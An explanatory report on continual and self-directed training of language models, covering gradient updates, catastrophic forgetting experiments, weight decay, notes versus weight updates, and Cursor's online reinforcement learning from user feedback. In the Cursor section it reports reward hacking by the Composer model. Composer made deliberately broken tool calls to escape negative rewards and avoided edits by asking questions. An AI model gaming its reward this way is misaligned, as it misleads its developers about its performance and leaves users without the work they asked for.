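# Continual and self-directed training of language models: what works now and what infrastructure limits it

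## How language models are trained, updated and served

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally change the weights in planned training runs, release the resulting model, and keep the weights fixed while people use it.

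Researchers and companies are now working on two departures from that routine. In continual training, a developer updates the weights repeatedly, starting each update from the result of the last. In self-directed training, an AI system chooses or carries out parts of the training that people normally decide, such as the data, the method or the weight change itself. Either can occur without the other, since engineers can run continual training by hand, and an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line) can run a single training job with no further updates. Both affect how fast AI development could go if AI systems did more of it, because the pace depends on how long an update takes and how often the work waits for a person.

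### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A model reads text as tokens, units that are usually a little smaller than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token in that vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The loss is a single number for how poor the predictions were. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, write it as

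L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The training program then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry measures how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. One step of training moves every weight a small distance the other way:

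new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.400, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the update changes the weight to 0.398. Krishnamurthy prints an excerpt from nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, in which four lines of code compute the loss, clear the old gradient, compute the new one and update the weights. Most large runs also rescale the gradient using its recent history, but the principle is the same. The program repeats this step for each batch of text.

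The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Developers commonly raise it from zero at the start of a run (the warm-up) and then lower it gradually, so that the last steps make only small corrections. This schedule makes it harder to resume training later.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The weights start out random, and the model learns to predict text from a corpus that Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which continues a text competently but does not reliably follow instructions.

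This phase needs many machines because it takes so much arithmetic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in early December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account. If a run takes a tenth of that number, or 10²⁵ operations, and one GPU (the kind of processor that does most AI training) sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that GPU would need about 800 years to finish the run. Ten thousand GPUs working together without interruption would need about a month.

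All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good responses and minimise the same kind of loss as before, now on the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses instead of copying examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them with a set of reward signals, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and their relative weight, which shapes how the finished model behaves.

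A rating can come from a second model trained on human rankings of answers, or from a program that checks the answer, such as a compiler, a unit test or a comparison with a known numerical result. Coding and mathematics are well suited to automated training because a program can check each attempt without a person judging it. Krishnamurthy notes that no such check exists for creative writing or good manners in conversation. Many of these methods also reduce the reward when the model's output drifts too far from that of the starting model, so that training for a high score does not damage abilities acquired in pretraining.

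### Context, adapters and weights

People say that a model has "learned" something whether it has only read it, somebody has trained an adapter for it, or its full weights have changed. These cases differ in what remains after a session (one conversation or task) ends.

A model's context window holds everything it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions windows of one to two million tokens in several models. A model can pick up a fact or a format from this text and use it immediately, but its weights do not change, and the window's contents are lost when the session ends. In a long session, the earliest text may drop out sooner. Krishnamurthy distinguishes this from forgetting during training, because no weights have changed.

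A memory file carries text across sessions by storing it outside the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents one arrangement. The model sends a request to create, edit or read a file, and the customer's application carries it out on storage the customer controls. A later session then reads the file into the context window. If the customer deletes the file or connects the next session to a different store, the model behaves as though the earlier session had never happened.

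An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The usual form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the network multiplies by W + s × B × A instead of the original matrix W. B and A are thin matrices learned in training, and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 128 adds about 1.05 million, a sixteenth as many. The adapter persists after the session as a file, but it has an effect only when the serving software loads it with the base model. Unloading it restores the original model exactly.

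Adapters save memory more than time. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with training all the weights on recent web text, using models of 1 and 3 billion weights. With a high enough rank, models trained with LoRA learned new facts about as well as fully trained ones, but the runs took about as long because each step still passes through the whole frozen network. Transformer argues that adapters suit small adjustments and cannot produce a large change in skill. The paper's test used questions about the news, so it does not settle whether that is true.

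The deepest way to change a model is to update its full weights. Developers save the result as a new checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which they can resume training or release a model. The change affects every user served from that checkpoint. Developers can't delete one lesson from the weights as they could delete a line from a file, so the dependable way to undo the change is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

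### How developers update released models

Developers today make changes to a model's weights in batches and ship them as new versions. Anthropic, for example, commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping the weights fixed for each model ID and releasing updated weights under a new ID. The software around the weights can still change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities, so customers may notice small differences in behaviour even when the model has not been retrained.

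OpenAI has repeatedly changed the weights of GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app while keeping the model's name. Between the model's launch in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, it released five major updates, each with new post-training. According to OpenAI, its staff test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one candidate. They then evaluate the candidate with standard test sets, hands-on trials by in-house experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users, after which people decide whether to launch it. OpenAI collected users' thumbs-up ratings and used them to train a later update; a rating does not change the weights immediately. OpenAI also keeps earlier versions, and when it withdrew the April 2025 update, fully restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

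It is doubtful that this series counts as continual training in the strict sense. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, which suggests that an update may repeat post-training with changes instead of building on the last released version.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date because its weights are fixed. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data run to July 2025, but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only to January 2025. The version is dated 29 September 2025, so the model already lacked recent events at release, and it will miss more of them until a successor replaces it.

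Releases are also an incomplete record of training. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining loss curves for their successive models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve ended with three internal models, from August, September and November, none of which the company had released. These models came in quick succession, but a point on a loss curve does not show whether a model started from random weights or from an earlier checkpoint.

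### Continuing from a checkpoint and starting again

Retraining from scratch mixes old and new text throughout the run, so the whole corpus keeps contributing to the gradient. When training continues from a checkpoint instead, the gradient comes only from the current round's data. Nothing in the ordinary loss function preserves what the model learned in earlier rounds, so a step that improves predictions on the new data can worsen them on the old. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model is trained on something new. Chen and colleagues describe it as a sharp decline in performance on previous tasks. The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data into each new round. Experiments described later examine how badly models forget when researchers write in one fact after another.

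The learning rate also makes it harder to continue training a finished model. A training run ends at a very low rate, at which the model would learn little from new data, but raising the rate again disturbs the weights. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by resuming training on the same data. The loss rose in every model whose learning rate was raised, and it recovered slowly, so part of the damage comes from raising the rate rather than from the new data.

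Continuing to train an existing model can still be worthwhile. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), every model that continued from a checkpoint with a fresh learning-rate warm-up did better than a model trained from scratch on the new corpus. A model that continued at a constant learning rate lost its lead after 200 billion tokens.

In *TiC-LM*, a longer test, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 3 billion weights on the first of 114 monthly web crawls, which ran from May 2013 to July 2024, and then updated it on each of the others in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of crawls, on 1.16 trillion tokens in all. The best continual recipe used 440 billion tokens and combined replay with a peak learning rate that fell from round to round. It nearly matched the retrained series on unseen web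 text with 2.6 times less compute. Without replay, the models forgot a significant amount of the older crawls. These results contradict Transformer's claim that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, at least at this scale.

Fresh web data also contain a good deal of accidental replay. Öncel and colleagues report that only about 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in the crawls they used had not appeared in an earlier crawl. They continue training the model before fine-tuning it, and the knowledge gained survived the fine-tuning. A developer who refreshes a base model this way must then repeat post-training and testing.

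### The steps of a training cycle

From the decision to change a model to the moment when people use the changed one, the work runs through seven steps:

1. Choose a goal, such as a new skill, a fault to correct or a later knowledge cutoff.
2. Prepare data or tasks: collect and filter text, write example responses, or build exercises together with a way of scoring them.
3. Obtain compute, which means securing GPUs and linking them by a fast network into a training cluster, so that they can train one model together.
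4. Launch the run with a chosen learning rate and other settings.
5. Monitor and repair: watch the loss, find faulty machines, restart from a checkpoint when the run breaks.
6. Evaluate the result against the goal and against what the old version could do.
7. Release it, or send the work back to an earlier step.

The cases that follow show who or what performs each step.

Monitoring and repair take effort because large runs are usually synchronous. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. Before updating the weights, the GPUs exchange these gradients over the network and average them, so that every copy of the model takes the same step. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each GPU also holds a part of the model whose output other GPUs need. If one GPU fails, the others are left waiting for its results. After a time limit, the software normally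 aborts the job. Engineers or an automatic system then replace the faulty machine, and the whole cluster reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. The risk grows with the number of machines. If each GPU broke down once in ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would stop nearly three times a day. Meta and ByteDance have published records of how often such failures happen in practice.

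## Writing new facts into a model one after another

A monthly refresh of web text spreads its changes over billions of tokens, and the developer can mix in old text to guard against forgetting. Learning on the job would require much smaller updates. A developer would write one fact into the weights, then another the next day, and expect the model to keep both. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, 2026) tests whether a model can learn and keep facts over twenty to one hundred such updates, called writes.

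### A test with invented facts

O'Neill works at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers. Most of his experiments, published in July 2026, used Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with about 4 billion weights. He needed facts that could not have been in the model's training data, so he had another language model generate 247 one-sentence facts about invented things. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradict a familiar expectation like this, so the model's answers are unlikely to be correct by chance.

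A model from a different family wrote five types of question about each fact, so that the questions would not echo the training material:

| Type | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | State the fact | What is unusual about Zorvathine and temperature? |
| Paraphrase | Recognise the fact in other words | What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? |
| Application | Use it in one step | How would you turn a solid piece into liquid? |
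| Composition | Combine it with general knowledge | Could a Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? |
| Counterfactual | Prefer it to the usual expectation | Does cooling make the solid metal melt or freeze? |

For comparison, the original model answered 1 to 7 per cent of the questions correctly without the fact, depending on the type of question, and 75 to 99 per cent with the fact in its prompt.

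A checking program and two language models graded the answers under a strict rule and a lenient one. Asked about the liquid nitrogen, a model might reply only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The lenient rule gives credit for this answer because the right conclusion follows from it, but the strict rule doesn't because the model didn't draw that conclusion. Lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy measures how often a model recites a fact without using it.

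The simplest way to write a fact into a model is to train on the bare statement. After 24 training steps, models trained this way correctly answered 97 per cent of the recall questions but only 21 to 23 per cent of the counterfactual ones, and training for eight times as many steps did not improve the counterfactual score. O'Neill also trained models on what he calls study data: paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications, and contrasts with the usual expectation. These models recalled the facts slightly less well but used them much better, scoring 45 to 50 per cent on the counterfactual questions. On composition they scored 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for models trained on bare statements and 83 per cent when the fact was in the prompt.

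The worked implications turned out to be unnecessary, because varied wording was enough. In a controlled comparison on 32 facts, training on bare statements left a 27.4-point gap between reciting a fact and using it. Training on 24 varied prompts that asked only for the fact or a paraphrase cut the gap to 5.4 points. The varied prompts still have to be written, and in SEAL, a system discussed later, the model itself writes the training material for its updates.

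### What survives later writes

In the main retention test, O'Neill wrote twenty facts into the model one after another. He trained an adapter on one fact, merged the adapter into the weights, and trained the next one on the changed model. After the twentieth write, he asked the model about all the earlier facts again, leaving out the counterfactual questions.

After the later writes, the model answered 1 per cent of the questions about facts written as bare statements, down from 65 per cent before them. It answered 46 per cent of the questions about facts written with study data. Much lighter training on bare statements damaged the model's general abilities less, but the model still answered only 6 per cent of the questions.

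In a longer run of one hundred writes with study data, accuracy on earlier facts fell to between 25 and 28 per cent and levelled off. In a second hundred-write experiment, it ended at 33 to 38 per cent with study data and 9 to 12 per cent with bare statements. These ranges cover both training adapters and training all the weights, so the small number of trained weights in an adapter does not explain the forgetting.

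In O'Neill's test, the method used for later writes affected how well the model retained a fact, but the method used to store the fact itself made no detectable difference. He stored 24 facts by each method, followed them with ten writes of each kind, and counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly straight after storage. When the later writes used study data, the model still answered 47.8 per cent of the questions about facts stored as bare statements and 44.2 per cent about facts stored with study data. When the later writes used bare statements, the figures were 9.0 and 7.8 per cent. A developer therefore can't protect a fact by storing it with study data and then writing later updates as bare statements.

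Part of this effect is general damage to the model. After a series of facts was written into it as bare statements, the model also became much worse at using a fact placed in its prompt, a task that does not rely on stored facts. The experiment therefore does not show that new statements selectively erase old ones.

### Forgotten facts leave a trace

A wrong answer does not reveal whether the fact has gone from the weights or whether the question no longer leads to it. O'Neill looked for a remnant by measuring the probability that the model gave to the original sentence at three moments: before the fact's own write, just after it, and at the end of the sequence. The share of the gain that remains is

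R = (log p at the end − log p before) / (log p just after − log p before)

If the log-probability of the sentence was −60 before the write, −10 just after it, and −25 at the end, R is 35/50, or 0.7, so 70 per cent of the gain remains. An R of 0 would mean that the later writes had returned the sentence to its old probability.

Facts on which the model now failed every question still kept a median of 57 per cent of their gain in probability after bare-statement training, and 67 per cent after training on study data. Both figures allow for the general rise in probability that the surrounding training gave to any sentence of this style. The second figure is weak evidence because the model failed every question on only three of the facts written with study data. After bare-statement training, 70 per cent of the wrong answers attached the content of the newest fact to the thing in the question.

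*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar result for skills. Part of the measured decline after fine-tuning is a recoverable failure to apply what the model learned, and freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents this failure. Still, raising the probability of one exact sentence falls far short of giving a model usable knowledge. In O'Neill's tests, the model answered questions about the written facts correctly 77 to 80 per cent of the time once he put the statements in the prompt, but a model never trained on them could have done the same.

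The model had poor access to new facts even before later writes interfered. He tested 14 pairs of facts with questions that require both. The model answered 32 per cent of them with both facts in the weights, against 91 per cent with both in the prompt. When he asked it to state a fact he had trained it on, it produced the right content 34 per cent of the time. Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, also report that models retrieve single new facts but struggle to reason over several steps with them. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, found that a model may also apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts, which they call priming.

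### Remedies for forgetting

Replay works because the training program computes a single gradient for a batch that mixes old and new text. If a change would improve predictions on the new text but worsen those on the old text, the old examples' contribution to the gradient opposes it. Hou and colleagues report that a small share of replay, combined with a renewed learning-rate warm-up, kept the loss of old abilities close to negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion weights. The developer must have kept the old data or be able to generate a substitute.

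Those results concern large bodies of text, but O'Neill tried a related method on single facts. After every twenty writes, he trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the facts so far at once. This restored general abilities, which were 12 points higher after one hundred writes than without the retraining. It did not improve recall of earlier facts, for reasons he could not explain. The model answered 25 per cent of questions about them correctly, compared with 28 per cent without it.

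Adapters confine the change to the product BA, which the network adds to the original matrix W. At the rank of 16 that O'Neill used in his main comparison, B and A hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, less than 1 per cent as many as the matrix itself. The developer can recover the original model only while the adapter remains a separate file. Once the developer merges BA into W, as in the sequential experiments, the next update starts from the altered matrix. Keeping a separate adapter for every fact would preserve W, but the serving software would have to select the right adapters for each question.

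Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) suspect that models forget because all tasks share the same trainable weights, so in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* they update only a small subset of those weights.

A third remedy penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation. The developer first runs examples of the old task through the model and averages the square of each weight's gradient. This gives an importance score Fᵢ, which is high if a small change to that weight would disturb the old predictions. Training on the new data then minimises

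L_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* its value after the old task, and λ the strength of the penalty. If two weights move equally far and one has an importance score of 100 while the other has a score of 1, the first adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Training therefore places most of the change in weights that the old task hardly uses. The scores describe the model near its old position, however, and become less accurate as the weights move away from it.

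O'Neill found a similar limit with a method that adjusts the updates themselves. At each step he estimated which part of the update would raise the loss on earlier facts and removed it. His estimates predicted the immediate effect of an update well, but not what the model would have forgotten by the end of the sequence. Removing the part he identified as harmful improved retention by only 1.4 points, no more than removing a random part of the same size did.

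The remaining remedy is to train the model on its own outputs. O'Neill tested a version called online context distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the original model with the new fact in its prompt. The student, which is the model being trained, writes an answer without seeing the fact. The teacher then computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in that answer, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After twenty writes, accuracy on earlier facts was 27 to 32 per cent with this method, compared with 14 per cent when the student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance. Both results come from models that had begun to break down and repeat themselves, and ordinary training on study data did better than either method.

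The choice of teacher made a larger difference. In a separate experiment, O'Neill used the latest updated model to teach each new fact, so errors from one round passed into the next. After twenty writes, the model's score on general tests had fallen by 31 points, and it correctly answered 21 per cent of the questions about earlier facts. When he used a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher throughout, general ability did not fall. Accuracy on earlier facts was 54 per cent, and no other sequential method in the experiment did better.

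### How far an update moves the model

Researchers can compare these methods by how much they change the model's behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before and after an update:

KL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

Here Q is the original model's probability for a token w, P is the updated model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the original model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the updated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. If the probabilities have not changed, it is zero. Researchers average the divergence over many positions in texts they did not train the model on.

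Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that how far training moves a model from its starting point predicts how much it forgets. This helps to explain why reinforcement learning tends to damage old abilities less than training on fixed examples. According to Hou and colleagues, fixed examples can pull a model far from its initial behaviour, while methods that learn from the model's own attempts are clearly better at limiting forgetting.

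O'Neill found the same relation when he wrote facts. Across twelve combinations of method, adapter size and schedule, the rank correlation between the divergence and the loss of general ability was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. In a second set of sixteen combinations, it was 0.95.

Divergence from the original model is a good warning sign of damage across methods, but two models equally far from the original can be in very different condition. In one experiment, he added a penalty to bare-statement training for each write that moved the model's outputs away from those of the model just before it. General ability fell by 66 points over twenty writes without the penalty and by 5 points with the strongest penalty, but the final distance from the original model did not shrink in proportion. Divergence is also a measure of damage to general abilities, not of how many earlier facts the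 model retains. Training with the frozen teacher protected general abilities completely, but the model still forgot many of the earlier facts.

### Keeping a model able to learn

A model that never forgets is still of little use for continual training if it becomes hard to teach. Researchers call the ability to keep learning plasticity. In research at Harvard, Han, Bordt and colleagues found that developers can influence plasticity during pretraining through a setting called weight decay (*Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, July 2026).

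Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, in addition to the change that the gradient makes:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × gradient

At a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay at the common default of 0.1 shrinks a weight of 0.400 by 0.00004 per step. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. Han and colleagues pretrained models of several families and sizes with different decay values, then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning tasks. Models pretrained with stronger decay performed better after fine-tuning, and further tests on language understanding, common sense and safety training gave the same result.

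The models with the lowest pretraining loss did not always do best afterwards. Developers often choose a base model by that loss, so they may be passing over models that would learn more later. Han and colleagues offer possible reasons for the effect. With stronger decay, simple classifiers could extract information from the models' internal representations more easily, the attention matrices had a simpler structure, and the models fitted their training text less tightly.

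They leave open whether the benefit holds in much larger models. Their tests measure how well a model learns in later training, not how much it retains through a long series of updates. Weight decay may therefore make each write more effective without solving the problem O'Neill describes. Developers also have to choose the weight decay before pretraining, so it doesn't help with existing models.

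### Whether the weights need to change at all

Since facts in the prompt work so much better than facts in the weights, some researchers doubt that continual training is necessary. A model could instead write notes on what it learned after each task and read the relevant ones before the next. The LessWrong essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes how companies already do much of this. Chat assistants keep summaries of past conversations, coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, and software condenses long sessions into a few thousand tokens. People can read, correct and delete such notes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

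One argument for changing the weights is that long contexts take up a lot of memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, and O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, point out that this store grows with the length of the context until it takes up more memory than the weights. They concluded in February 2026 that systems which learn continuously must move information from the context into the weights. Five months later, O'Neill called weights "the wrong system of record" for facts that a model must retrieve, combine and keep. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because his experiments cover only separate facts, and he leaves open whether fine-tuned skills fade in the same way.

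Notes seem least adequate for skills. The LessWrong essay argues that a model reading its context probably recombines abilities it already has, while training could give it new ones. A commenter adds that unwritten knowledge of how an organisation gets its work done is also hard to put in a file. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to general-purpose AI. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he argues that current safety regulation assumes training ends before deployment begins, and that models that keep learning would remove that boundary.

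*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts the two approaches through the same tests. Its main experiments gave eight methods a series of learning stages on Qwen3-8B, with an equal computing budget for each method within a test. Two of the methods change only text: GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE edits a list of lessons. Among those that change the weights, SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, SDFT trains the model while holding it close to its own previous version, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The results depend on what changes in the world:

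| What changes | Updating the text | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks follow one another | GEPA learned the second task quickly, then lost nearly all the gain during the third | SDFT ended at or above its starting level on all three |
| Wikipedia facts change from month to month | GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained modestly without that trade-off; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
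| Company filings give weak clues to share prices | GEPA and ACE became worse at predicting later years | SDFT reached about 62 per cent on later years; GRPO became worse |
| Each step in a Gmail task builds on the last | ACE raised a larger model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent | SFT raised Qwen3-8B's success on them from zero to 40 per cent |

The filings test gives the best evidence for changing the weights. A single filing is a weak predictor of the share price, so a method can improve only by learning a faint pattern from many examples. GEPA just added generic advice on financial analysis to its instructions. The Wikipedia test does not clearly favor either changing the weights or leaving them alone, because the method that learned the most new facts never changed the weights but still damaged old facts. In the Gmail test, SFT trained the model on a stronger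 model's successful attempts, so the gain does not show that a model can learn from its own experience.

Neither study fully tests notes. GEPA and ACE keep everything in one text that the model always reads, whereas a practical system would search a large store and load only what it needs. O'Neill placed the right fact in the prompt himself, so his 91 per cent for pairs of facts is what a notes system could achieve if its search never failed.

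Google researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by changing the architecture. Their Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights while the model reads, with larger updates for surprising input, while the rest of the model stays fixed. A successor, Hope, contains blocks that update at different speeds. A Llama 3 model with such blocks learned two rare languages in succession and stayed close to its original level in the first, according to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*. The largest Titans experiment used only 760 million weights. The approach also makes serving more expensive, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights, and each user would need a separate memory network. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope's approach probably just makes a model forget a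 little less.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more optimistic, predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reports. The results published that July fall short of this, though they come from small open models and provide little evidence of what Anthropic or its competitors may have built internally. Whether the prediction comes true also depends on what counts as satisfying. A good system of notes might be enough for a company that wants an assistant to remember its customers. Liu asks for a system that gathers its own training data from new experiences, works out what problem it is solving, and adds what it learns without overwriting the rest. In the fact-writing study, by contrast, O'Neill chose the data, method and timing of every update.

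## Updating a deployed model from its users' feedback

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains models on data from its users' everyday behaviour and replaces the deployed model several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the method for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) extends it to Composer, a coding agent. All figures on the two models come from the company.

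### How one update works

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. When the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, and the user accepts it with the Tab key or keeps typing. Cursor records what was on the screen, what the model suggested and what the user did.

The company then turns each record into a reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

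The next step changes the weights so that the average reward rises. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, because it assigns a probability to each action it could take. The policy gradient is

gradient of average reward = average of [R(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s)]

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to that action, and R is the reward. The gradient of log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. A positive reward moves them that way and a negative one moves them back.

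Suppose that a single number z decides whether the model shows a suggestion, with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0 the model shows it half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability of showing it is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two outcomes have these effects:

- If the user accepts, z changes by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375, and the probability of showing such a suggestion rises from 50 to 50.9 per cent.
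- If the user rejects, z changes by 0.1 × −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.0125, and the probability falls to 49.7 per cent.

When users accept 40 per cent of these suggestions, z rises by an average of 0.0075 for each one shown, and when they accept 10 per cent, it falls by the same amount. In a real network, the update spreads this change across the huge number of weights that z depends on. Users only have to react to the suggestion they saw, without supplying the right answer.

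For Composer, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, distil them into rewards and adjust all the model's weights. They then test the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, the company's own test of software engineering, and deploy it if they find no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. They don't say how many interactions it involves or whether a person approves each checkpoint.

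### Why old feedback loses value

The formula averages over actions taken by the model being updated. Once Cursor changes the weights, its existing records come from a slightly different model. If the old model showed some kind of suggestion 80 per cent of the time and the new one shows it 20 per cent of the time, the records contain four times as many examples of it as the new model would produce. The training program can correct for this by multiplying each example by the ratio of the new probability to the old, here 0.25.

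The correction works badly in the opposite case, when the new model often does something the old one rarely did. If the new model takes an action 50% of the time and the old one took it 1% of the time, each of the few recorded examples counts fifty times, and the update depends on the reactions of a handful of users. The records contain nothing about actions the old model never took. Jackson and colleagues add that training on outdated data makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

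Cursor therefore has to deploy each checkpoint and wait for users to react before it can take the next step. According to Jain, rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million in that time, but he does not say how many of them are used in an update. The batches have to be large because the signal is noisy. For example, a programmer may reject a good suggestion because their plan has changed. If most of the two hours is spent collecting reactions, a service with a hundredth of Tab's traffic would need about a week to collect as many.

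How quickly users respond also limits how quickly a model can be updated. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Such feedback would be rarer but more informative, since the user would be judging finished work. It would also lengthen the training cycle, because an agent that works overnight can't earn a reward until someone looks at the result in the morning, however fast the training cluster is.

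### What Cursor gained, and how the models exploited the reward

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

Whether users accept a suggestion is an imperfect measure of whether it helps them. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, and found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

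Cursor evaluated Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving some users the new model and others the old one. The new model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for these modest gains. The first two measures also closely resemble the feedback the model was trained on, so they are weak evidence that it became better at programming. Cursor attributes the larger improvement in a later model, Composer 2.5, to scaled-up training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods.

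Training on real users' sessions avoids an error that simulation introduces. Developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but a model that stands in for the programmer will get some reactions wrong.

Training on users' feedback also lets a model exploit flaws in how data is collected and scored, and Composer did so in at least two ways. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed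 the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done, and that each exploit amounts to a bug report. The two examples only partly support this, because Cursor's engineers diagnosed the faults and rewrote the reward. The five-hour loop therefore runs by itself only while its scoring rules work.

### Learning from a hundred conversations

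Few companies have Cursor's traffic. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a deployed model can learn from far less feedback. Users talk to the model through an ordinary chat interface. One GPU serves the model while another trains a LoRA adapter on incoming conversations, and the system loads the updated adapter into the running server.

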